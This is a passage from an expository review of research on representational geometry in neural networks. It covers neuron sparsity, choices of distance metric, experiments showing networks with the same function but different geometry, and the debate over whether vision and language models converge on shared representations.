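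A neuron with a clear meaning doesn't prove that its axis is special, since other directions might be just as clear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, finding that MLP neurons are already as sparse as the directions found by sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to find a better set of directions, in which each input activates only a few.

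Researchers disagree about how sparse neuron activations are. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the part of the model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token if the same rise in error was allowed. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, which makes its activations harder to read even if each neuron is clear.

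These findings fit the theorems, which single out the units inside MLPs. They make it unlikely that rotated versions of those layers would be as useful for interpretation, but they don't determine the distances between activations. In many current models, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which is a plain weighted sum. Tripling the weights in that sum and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by three changes how far apart two inputs' activations are, as it did for the car and the bus, without changing the output or the neuron's meaning.

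### Choosing a metric on principle

If the ordinary metric is arbitrary, one can try to replace it by one with a justification. Cain discusses whitening, which rescales the representation space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened distance between *u* and *v* is

√((*u* − *v*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*u* − *v*)).

When *h* becomes *Dh*, Σ becomes *D*Σ*D*ᵀ, and the two changes cancel. Linearly equivalent versions of a network therefore have the same whitened distances. In both A and B, the whitened distance from the car is 2.04 to the cat, 2.72 to the dog and 2.80 to the bus.

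The car's nearest neighbour in A is now its furthest. Only the bus activates the second unit, so the activations vary little in that direction, and whitening stretches it. This is a doubtful improvement, since a direction with little variation may carry mostly noise. The result also depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If we leave out the cat and whiten again, the dog, the car and the bus are all 2.45 apart. This is Kornblith's dilemma again, because with three inputs and two centred units, whitening makes all the distances equal.

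Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a metric based on meaning in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). Some concepts can vary independently. A word can be English or French, for instance, and masculine or feminine, in any combination. Park and colleagues want the directions for such concepts to be perpendicular, and call an inner product that makes them so a causal inner product. They show that, under certain assumptions, one can obtain it from the covariance of the output weights *g*(*y*) over the whole vocabulary:

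⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Cov(*g*)⁻¹ *b*,

where *a* and *b* are directions in the space of output weights. In the language model LLaMA-2, most pairs of independent concepts did come out nearly perpendicular.

Like whitening, this gives the same answer for every linearly equivalent model. It needs no sample of inputs, but it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however rare. It also assumes that, for a randomly chosen token, knowing the value of one concept doesn't help predict the value of an independent one.

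For activation vectors, the corresponding inner product uses Cov(*g*) itself instead of its inverse. The squared distance between the vectors for inputs *x* and *x*′ is then the variance, over the vocabulary, of

log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*y* | *x*′).

Two inputs are close if the model gives similar relative probabilities to every token after each. This distance has a clear meaning and does not depend on how the network scales its units. But it depends only on output probabilities, so anyone who has all of them can calculate it without looking at the activations.

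## Experiments with networks built to separate geometry from function

The theorems show that two networks can behave identically and still arrange their activations differently. They don't show how large the difference is in a working classifier, or whether ordinary training ever produces it. Several research groups have studied these questions with networks whose geometry, function or training data they control.

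### The same outputs with different distances

Cain trained two small classifiers, applied an invertible linear map to the last hidden layer of each, and adjusted the output weights to cancel it. One classifier recognised handwritten digits. The other sorted CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and got 68 per cent of its test images right. Every prediction stayed the same, as expected mathematically, and the scores behind the predictions changed only by rounding error, about 0.00001.

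The cosine similarities between activation vectors changed by an average of 0.133 for the digits and 0.050 for the photographs. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and the Jaccard similarity of the two lists averaged 0.72 in both classifiers.

A Jaccard similarity of 0.72 means that roughly 16 per cent of the neighbours changed. If two lists of ten share *s* neighbours, the score is *s*/(20 − *s*), so lists that score 0.72 share about 8.4. Cain puts the change at about 28 per cent by mistaking the score for the share of neighbours kept.

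The effect grows with the strength of the map. Cain measured strength by the condition number, which is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest. A condition number of 1 leaves all the cosines unchanged. At 20, the average cosine in the CIFAR-10 classifier changed by 0.081 and the Jaccard score fell to 0.63, or about 7.7 shared neighbours out of ten. The single nearest neighbour changed for 37 per cent of the images. These neighbour scores count every swap equally, so replacing one picture of a dog with another affects them as much as replacing it with a truck, although only the second swap would mislead someone who wanted to know how the network groups animals.

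Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, produced much larger changes. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, which are simple enough that one can write down every set of weights that solves a given task. In their example, each item has a random input vector, and the network must output the item's place in a hierarchy of categories. They found a solution in which the items' hidden activation vectors form the shape of an elephant. The network still places every item correctly, but the similarities between these vectors don't reflect the hierarchy.

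Besides applying an invertible map, we can alter a hidden layer's geometry by adding information that the output ignores. Suppose we give network A, from the example with the dog, cat, car and bus, a third unit that responds to the picture's brightness and has an outgoing weight of zero. The output can't change, but if the unit is active enough, the network's distances will mostly reflect brightness. Even a measure unaffected by linear maps will detect this change. A linear map can predict the old activations from the new ones by dropping the third unit, but it can't generally predict the new ones from the old. Braun and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their linear networks. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on how much irrelevant information each carried than on whether the two computed the same function.

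They repeated the elephant demonstration with a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 images, displayed as a grid of light and dark squares, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, but its probabilities could change, so its function was preserved less strictly than in Cain's experiments.

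### Why training avoids most of these solutions

Braun and colleagues asked what might favour more orderly solutions than the elephant, which nobody would expect a network to reach by chance. They found that robustness to noise in the weights favours them. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, because both depend only on the network's overall mapping from input to output.

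A single hidden unit is enough to see why. Let its incoming weight be *a* and its outgoing weight *b*, and suppose the task requires *ab* = 1. If each weight is off by a small random amount with variance *s*², the variance of the error in the product is approximately

*s*²(*a*² + *b*²).

This is 2*s*² when *a* = *b* = 1 and about 100*s*², fifty times as much, when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. The incoming weight also determines how far apart the unit's activations for different inputs are, so minimizing the error fixes those distances too.

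For a whole linear network, the corresponding quantity is the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared output weights. Braun and colleagues proved that every solution that minimises this sum has the same Gram matrix. In the hierarchy task, items closer in the hierarchy then have more similar activation vectors. Minimising the sum of the squared weights, as weight decay encourages, also gives a unique Gram matrix, but this one mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have geometries that don't match perfectly, even when the task and data fully determine each geometry.

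The ReLU networks behaved similarly. Braun and colleagues trained eight of them, then rescaled units, duplicated units or added useless ones without changing any output. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals as noise in the weights increased.

This makes elephants poor evidence about ordinary networks. Cain's maps are also poor evidence, because a layer of ReLU units could not produce most of them with its own weights. But Braun and colleagues analysed which solutions exist and how robust they are, not which ones a training algorithm finds. They suggest that training tends towards small weights and therefore towards the orderly solutions. Their MNIST network, which started from small weights, did have an orderly geometry before they altered it.

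Separate training runs can still arrange the same classes differently. Nielsen and colleagues saw clusters change places across ten copies of one image classifier, each trained on CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer had only two units, so the ten classes formed clusters in different directions around a centre, and each cluster had two immediate neighbours. In all ten networks, cars were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. If the order were random, any given pair would be neighbours in about two runs out of ten. Planes and birds were neighbours in five networks. In four others, frogs lay between them, and in the remaining network the order differed more.

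Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating two classes with very similar pictures would hurt performance, while other classes can go in several equally good places. If so, the relation between cats and dogs reflects a requirement of the task, while the relation between planes and birds depends partly on the starting weights. Someone who examined only one of these networks couldn't tell which relations the task requires and which depend partly on the starting weights.

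The two networks in the earlier example of trucks, ships and horses had an average canonical correlation of only 0.55, despite nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18). No one altered these networks after training, so their disagreement arose more naturally than in Cain's experiments, though their outputs also differed. Their two-unit layer is also artificial. In a layer with hundreds of units, a cluster can be close to many others at once, so there are fewer trade-offs between arrangements.

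### Similar distances from different features

The opposite failure is a high similarity score for two systems that work differently. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that registers only how shiny an object is and another that registers only its shape. Light bulbs resemble balloons in both respects and differ from dogs in both. On a set of such objects, the two systems would have similar dissimilarity matrices even though they have no feature in common.

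A test of this in real networks used two image classifiers. One was trained normally on CIFAR-10. The other was trained on the same pictures with a single pixel added to each, in a position that depended on the picture's class. This second classifier learned to use only the pixel, so its accuracy was perfect on pictures with the pixel and close to chance on pictures without it.

Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that the distances between the ten positions matched the distances between the ten classes in the normal network. When they showed both networks pictures with the pixel, the RSA score was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not match the normal network's geometry or when the pictures had no pixel.

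Dujmović and colleagues obtained similar results with brain recordings. Other researchers had recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while macaques viewed photographs of objects. A network that relied on a well-placed patch in each photograph matched these recordings as closely as a network that had learned to recognise the objects themselves. For a human dataset, the team used only broad groupings to position the pixels, instead of copying the brain's distances. They put the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for inanimate things, with faces and bodies grouped within that arrangement. The resulting network matched the human recordings as well as a normal one did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

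This result reproduces the earlier example of the map of the house, shop and station in a trained network. The pixel network's geometry is about positions on a screen, and it matches the geometry of object categories because someone arranged the positions that way. This is a problem for the view that relations among activations are all there is to content, since that view implies that the pixel network and the normal one represent nearly the same things as long as every picture has its pixel. A defender could answer that the networks should be compared on all possible inputs, including pictures without the pixel, where their geometries differ. But researchers always compare networks on a limited set of inputs, and in a set of natural photographs they may not know which features occur together.

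Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments show only that such mistakes are possible, because they planted every misleading feature themselves. They acknowledge that someone would still have to find such a feature in the photographs used in brain research, which is difficult. But matching the human dataset required only a coarse grouping of living and inanimate things, and colour, texture and shape could all follow that grouping in ordinary photographs. A researcher can reduce the risk by choosing pictures in which these features don't all follow the same grouping, such as pictures of shiny dogs and dull balloons.

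### Similar distances with different units or different learning

RSA and CKA compare inputs, which are the rows of an activation table. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) instead compares units, which are the columns. It treats each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, so units that respond to the same inputs lie close together. In some networks the units form distinct specialized groups, and in others they vary gradually, with no clear boundaries.

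Bertram and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise MNIST digits in the usual way, and another 20 with an extra objective that rewarded units with the same preferred digit for responding alike. Both groups recognised about 98.5 per cent of the digits. The first column of figures below gives the average similarity among the ordinary networks, and the second gives the similarity between the specialised networks and the ordinary ones.

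| Measure | Ordinary with ordinary | Specialised with ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (as a share of variance explained) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

By the first three measures, a specialised network resembled an ordinary one as closely as the ordinary ones resembled each other. But units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected in the specialised networks. These networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28 per cent correct, against 32 per cent for the ordinary networks).

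The networks were built to produce this result using an extra objective, and it is less surprising than it may sound. Rotating a set of activation vectors can turn specialised units into mixed ones without changing any distance, so a measure based on distances cannot detect such differences. The results on blurred digits are more concerning because the networks behave differently on them. Comparing distances among the activations for blurred digits might have revealed this, but a researcher who had only clean digits would have had no warning.

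Bertram and colleagues also examined recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, where nobody had manipulated the organisation. RSA and CKA between a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons and the full population were close to their maximum. Both scores were high whether the sample was spread across all the types of neuron or came from a few tight groups. Classifying stimuli by their nearest neighbours did distinguish the two kinds of sample in some recordings. In one set, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons came from tight groups.

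Systems with identical geometry can also differ in how they learn. *The Geometry of Updates* proves this for the final layer. When a network makes an error, training changes the weight between each hidden unit and each answer in proportion to the unit's activation multiplied by the error for that answer. If *a* and *a*′ are the activation vectors for two examples, and *e* and *e*′ are the lists of errors, the inner product of the two updates is

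(*a*·*a*′)(*e*·*e*′).

Suppose two tasks use the same network and the same pictures, but one is to tell cats from dogs and the other is to tell indoor pictures from outdoor ones. The activations are identical, so RSA and CKA both equal 1. If each task can produce errors only on its own answers, then *e*·*e*′ is zero, and the two tasks change entirely different weights.

The theorem follows almost immediately, since errors depend on the correct answers and a comparison of activations doesn't include those. It covers the extreme case of tasks with no answers in common, but people routinely reuse one model for tasks with different answers, and they use such comparisons to decide which data to train it on. In one experiment, the language model Llama-3.1-8B received prompts with a fixed wording, and only the required answer word varied between tasks. Comparing activations identified the best task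 for initial training in 20 per cent of cases, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors succeeded in 66.7 per cent. When the tasks also differed in their text, the two methods worked about equally well.

### Easy features that dominate the geometry

Cain's maps, the elephants, the planted pixels and the specialised units all took deliberate effort. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a mismatch that ordinary training produces. In their example, a small network learned two yes-or-no properties of a string of zeros and ones. A weighted sum of the digits was enough to compute the easy property, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly and got them right on new strings.

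In the last hidden layer, both properties serve the same function, which is to let the output weights separate yes from no. But the easy property accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5 per cent, so distances between activation vectors mostly reflected the easy property. A plot of the main directions of variation would have shown clear clusters for the easy property and hardly any sign of the hard one.

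RSA scores overstated some similarities in what the networks computed and understated others. Networks that computed both properties scored as very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard property did not score as especially similar to one another. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard properties resembled networks trained on several easy ones more than they resembled each other.

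Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. The other part is that a network can often compute a nonlinear property in several ways that no linear map connects. The standard example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, *p* and *q*, is on. One network might have a unit for "only *p*" and another for "only *q*", and add them. A second might have a unit for "neither" and another for "both", and subtract their sum from 1. These are the activation vectors:

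| Inputs that are on | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| only *p* | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| only *q* | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| both | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both networks compute XOR without error. The first gives "neither" and "both" the same vector and puts "only *p*" and "only *q*" furthest apart, and the second does the reverse. All other distances are 1 in both networks. Their RSA score, using Spearman's correlation, is −1, the lowest possible. Neither solution is strange, and a network could plausibly learn either.

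Lampinen, Chan and Hermann reported the original experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They found related effects when one feature was more common in the data or came earlier in a sequence. The effects also occurred in transformers and in networks designed for images, and generally persisted with weight decay and different training algorithms. Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, where the researchers could list all the features in advance. It is harder to establish how much of a language model's computation lies in directions with little variance, because nobody has such a list for a language model.

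Using CCA instead doesn't solve the problem. CCA would give the hard property full weight despite its small size, but it would give the same weight to any noise in dimensions of the last hidden layer that don't affect the outputs. At most two dimensions can affect them, because the network has only two outputs.

### Available information and mechanism

Defenders of RSA can reply that much of this criticism is directed at a claim they don't make. Dujmović and colleagues report that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen see an advantage in leaving out which neuron does what, as a geometry does, because a later stage of processing may need only the information in the population as a whole. Dujmović and colleagues agree that this is useful, and say they are criticizing the inferences people draw, not RSA itself. Bertram and colleagues likewise conclude that RSA and CKA are informative about how well one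 can read out a population's responses to a given set of inputs.

The reply works well for the specialised units, which differ from ordinary ones mainly in organisation. It works less well for the pixel experiments. Both networks contain the information needed to tell the ten classes apart, as their similar geometries suggest, but it would be wrong to infer that both had learned what a dog looks like.

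It works least well for the easy and hard properties. The output weights can read the hard property perfectly, so the information is fully available, yet it barely affects the distances. Cain's maps also keep all the information but change which inputs are neighbours. Distances therefore can't directly measure what information a layer contains. They better indicate what a reader could recover from noisy activations, since noise of a given size is less likely to confuse two inputs that lie far apart.

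Lampinen and colleagues still think analysing representations is worthwhile. The easy property does affect the network's output, and a network that computes both properties resembles one that computes only the easy one because they share a computation. The mistake would be to assume that the visible part of the computation is all of it. As an extreme case, they point to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but the intermediate results look meaningless without the key. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and similar limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

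Because a network's geometry can so easily fail to reflect its function, Lampinen and colleagues find it more interesting that separately trained systems often have similar geometry. They offer two explanations. The systems may all have learned the same easy features, which then dominate every comparison. Or there may be few solutions that a network can compute efficiently and that training can find, in which case the systems would also agree on the harder features.

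## Surveys of whether trained models share the same relations

Many geometries can serve the same task, so independently trained models could easily arrange the same inputs differently. If they arrange them similarly, something besides their outputs must determine the arrangement. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups looked for such similarity among dozens of existing models, some trained only on text and others only on images. The groups used many of the same models and mostly the same 1,024 captioned pictures, but reached conflicting conclusions.

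### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever data and objectives they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. The shadows correspond to the texts and images in the training data, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the reality that produced them.

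A language model and a vision model can't take the same inputs, so the main test used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Huh and colleagues gave each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model, then treated the two activation vectors as representations of one item. They computed neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Overlap between the two kinds of model tended to be higher when the language model predicted text better, and also when the vision model was better.

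The highest overlap was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They had tried CKA first, but it showed a very weak trend even among models of the same kind. They thought CKA was too strict for their purpose because its score depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

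"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why models might converge on similar representations. First, the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Second, a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, training favours simple solutions, so large models don't use their extra capacity to build more complicated ones than they need.

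They also described an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a series of events, and every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one of them. Contrastive learning with InfoNCE then gives a model inner products that equal, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If mountains and trails each appear in 10 per cent of scenes and appear together in 5 per cent, this is log 5, or about 1.6. Replacing every event by its picture or its sentence doesn't change the probabilities, so a model of pictures and a model of sentences learn the same inner products, and therefore the same distances.

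Real captions don't correspond to pictures one to one. Many pictures fit the caption "a dog", and it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the overlap, as expected if missing information had been lowering it.

### Scores that unrelated networks would get

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can also rise with model size when there is no agreement at all. Suppose two networks have nothing to do with each other. For any input, the *k* nearest neighbours in one network are then a random selection from the other *n* − 1 inputs as far as the second network is concerned. Each has a chance of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being a neighbour there, so the expected overlap is

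*k* / (*n* − 1).

With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.01, however many units the networks have.

The chance level of CKA does depend on the number of units, *d*, and is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula. If *P* and *P*′ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, the average CKA over random pairings of the inputs is

√(*PP*′) / (*n* − 1).

The effective dimension is the number of directions in which the activations vary, with weak directions counting for less. For 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers have an expected CKA of 0.1 if each has an effective dimension of 100, and 0.5 if each has an effective dimension of 500. Wider models can therefore have higher CKA with any other model, even an unrelated one.

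Searching for the best pair of layers inflates scores further. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the highest of 900 chance scores will usually be well above the average. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so width and depth both inflate their scores.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with a random one. They used the same shuffle for every layer, recomputed the scores for all pairs of layers and again kept the highest. After 200 shuffles, they put the shuffled scores and the real score in order and took the 191st of the 201 as a threshold. If the real score is *T* and the threshold is *c*, the calibrated score is

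(*T* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

or zero if *T* is below *c*. A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14, and a perfect score stays at 1. Unrelated models get a calibrated score above zero at most 5 per cent of the time.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and at 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so they concluded that models increasingly share neighbours but not the distances to them.

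Gröger and colleagues named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

### Larger collections of pictures

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1 per cent, but they may not be very close to it. In a collection this small, a photograph of a car may have the same closest match in two models simply because there are few other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with millions of items, the closest match in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the closest match in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

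They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but looked for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for *k* = 1. An overlap of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times chance, but models with the same representation would agree at every scale. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When *k* was always 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable.

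The link with language ability also depended on scale. In a collection of a million items, better language models still overlapped more with DINOv2 for *k* = 10,000, but no longer for *k* = 10. Koepke and colleagues then repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. Overlap levelled off among models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but kept rising somewhat when they ranked the models by how well they predicted text or completed everyday descriptions.

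Short captions may lower the measured agreement between vision and language models, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA.

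A few directions of large variation dominate CKA, whereas RSA gives weight to the order of all the distances. RSA peaked at 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The details matched between models of the same kind, so the weaker directions weren't just noise. Vision and language models thus seem to share a broad layout of categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*.

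This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found local agreement without global agreement. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not very local, so the agreement that remained after calibration was coarse.

### Agreement on spanning trees

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances to global measures that use them. The global measures might have lost their trend either because they are global or because they use distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by using a global measure that ignores distances.

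They built a minimum spanning tree in each representation space. This involves going through the pairs of points from closest to furthest and linking each pair unless a chain of links already joins them. A tree on *n* points always has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that two models have in common. In the earlier example, the car's nearest neighbour differs between networks A and B, but both trees link the dog to the cat, the cat to the car and the car to the bus. The spanning-tree overlap is therefore 1, while the neighbour overlap is 0.75.

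All 204 pairs of models had more spanning-tree overlap than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You and colleagues concluded that models also converge globally. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log *a* − log *b*| / τ),

where *a* and *b* are its lengths in the two models, measured relative to the longer distances in each. A small τ makes the test strict. At τ = 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 1 per cent keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and one whose lengths differ by 10 per cent keeps almost none.

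The scores were about 85 per cent of their unweighted values with τ = 1, and less than 6 per cent with τ = 0.01. A stricter test must lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. But the scores also rose less steeply with model size, both for neighbours and for spanning trees, which is better evidence that distances converge less. The mild drop at τ = 1 suggests that models disagree moderately about the lengths of shared links, typically by roughly 15 to 20 per cent.

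### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they use different criteria for whether two models share the same relations. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. The table orders some of these criteria from strongest to weakest.

| What must be the same in both models | Score that depends on it |
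|---|---|
| All distances | none of those above |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | linear CKA |
| The order of all distances | RSA with ranks |
| The order of distances from each input | none of those above |
| The *k* nearest inputs to each input | neighbour overlap |

The order of all distances determines both the spanning tree and the neighbours, but neither of these determines the other, as A and B illustrate, so spanning trees form a separate branch below that order. Shi and colleagues call their view the Lattice Representation Hypothesis because a lattice, in mathematics, is an ordering that branches and rejoins in a certain way. They propose describing what two models share by the set of criteria both models pass. This is closer to a definition than to a prediction, but it shows the problem that Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from the bottom of the table, while the Platonic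 hypothesis in its idealised form concerns the top.

The ordering also helps explain the results on spanning trees. A tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because the input has no other links when the procedure reaches that pair. Across the pairs of models that Shi and colleagues tested, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. Most pairs of models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, so there is some agreement beyond nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues found no clear evidence that this further agreement grows with model size.

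They attribute the collapse in larger collections at least partly to the change of scale, since a fixed *k* covers shorter distances as a collection grows. When the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, overlap at *k* = 10 fell by a factor of eleven for pairs of a vision and a language model, but hardly fell for copies of one language model trained from different starting weights. This agrees with Koepke and colleagues' main point that vision and language models share less at finer scales.

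Shi and colleagues raise a more serious objection to Gröger and colleagues. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. Calibration turns these scores into 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model appears less similar. But its 0.40 may have come from a layer where chance would produce only 0.10, in which case the increase was real.

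Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score, but in Pythia it grew more slowly. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that Gröger and colleagues' result does not settle whether models converge globally.

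That conclusion is fair, but the evidence for a global trend is weak. It includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for statistical significance. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best one should have avoided the problem. Shi and colleagues had predicted that this would preserve the trend on LLaMA-1, but it reversed the trend, to −0.88. Some trends also depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing models. Without this step, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer changed from positive to strongly negative on both neighbour overlap and CKA.

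Most of the remaining mismatch between vision and language models is in which items are closer together, not in how the distances are scaled. Shi and colleagues fitted a curve that could bend one model's distances in any way that kept their order. It explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight line did. If the models had put distances in the same order but stretched the long ones differently, the curve would have explained much more.

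### Noise and the amount of data

These surveys compare finished models, which differ in size, data and training all at once. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained small networks so that they could vary the data alone. In their simplest case, the correct output is a weighted sum of *d* input numbers plus random noise, and two linear networks learn it from separate sets of *n* examples. Let α be *n*/*d*, and let *s* be the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variance of the true weights to that of the noise. Under simplifying assumptions, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

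*s* / (*s* + 1/(α − 1)) if α is above 1, and

α*s* / (*s* + 1/(1 − α)) if α is below 1.

Cleaner data always increases agreement between the networks, but more data can reduce it. With 200 input numbers and *s* = 5, the correlation is 0.42 for 140 examples, 0 for 200, 0.33 for 220 and 0.83 for 400. When there are as many examples as weights to learn, each network can only just fit its examples, noise included. Small amounts of noise then cause large errors in the weights, which differ between the networks. With many more examples, the noise averages out.

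Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in ReLU networks and in image classifiers trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced by random ones. They measured agreement by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in the other. Agreement was lowest near the point where the networks could just fit their training data, though it didn't fall to zero.

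Greater agreement didn't reliably mean greater accuracy either. In the linear case with plenty of data, networks trained on cleaner examples agreed more but were no more accurate on new examples. With very little data, they agreed more but were less accurate. This is a problem for treating agreement as a sign that models are getting closer to the truth. However, Umar and Laio did not compare vision with language, and their networks were far smaller than those in the surveys.

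### What the agreement could be about

A shared world could explain why trained models have similar neighbours, but so could similarities in how the models were built and trained. The photographs and texts they learned from came from people, who tend to photograph and write about the same kinds of things. CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned pictures, overlapped more with language models than other vision models did, and the overlap fell after further training on ImageNet's category labels. Shi and colleagues' theorem on contrastive learning shows that the training objective can matter too. Architecture is harder to rule out because all the vision and language models in the 204 pairs were transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

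Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models of text, images and sound share a structure with one another and with recordings of brain activity. Some of the evidence they review is weak. In one study of people listening to stories, the similarities among brain responses to words had an average correlation of only 0.086 with the similarities in the better of two language models. But they mainly aim to separate the claim that a shared structure exists from four others: that it is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend only the claim that it exists and reject the last, which they take to be the Platonic hypothesis.

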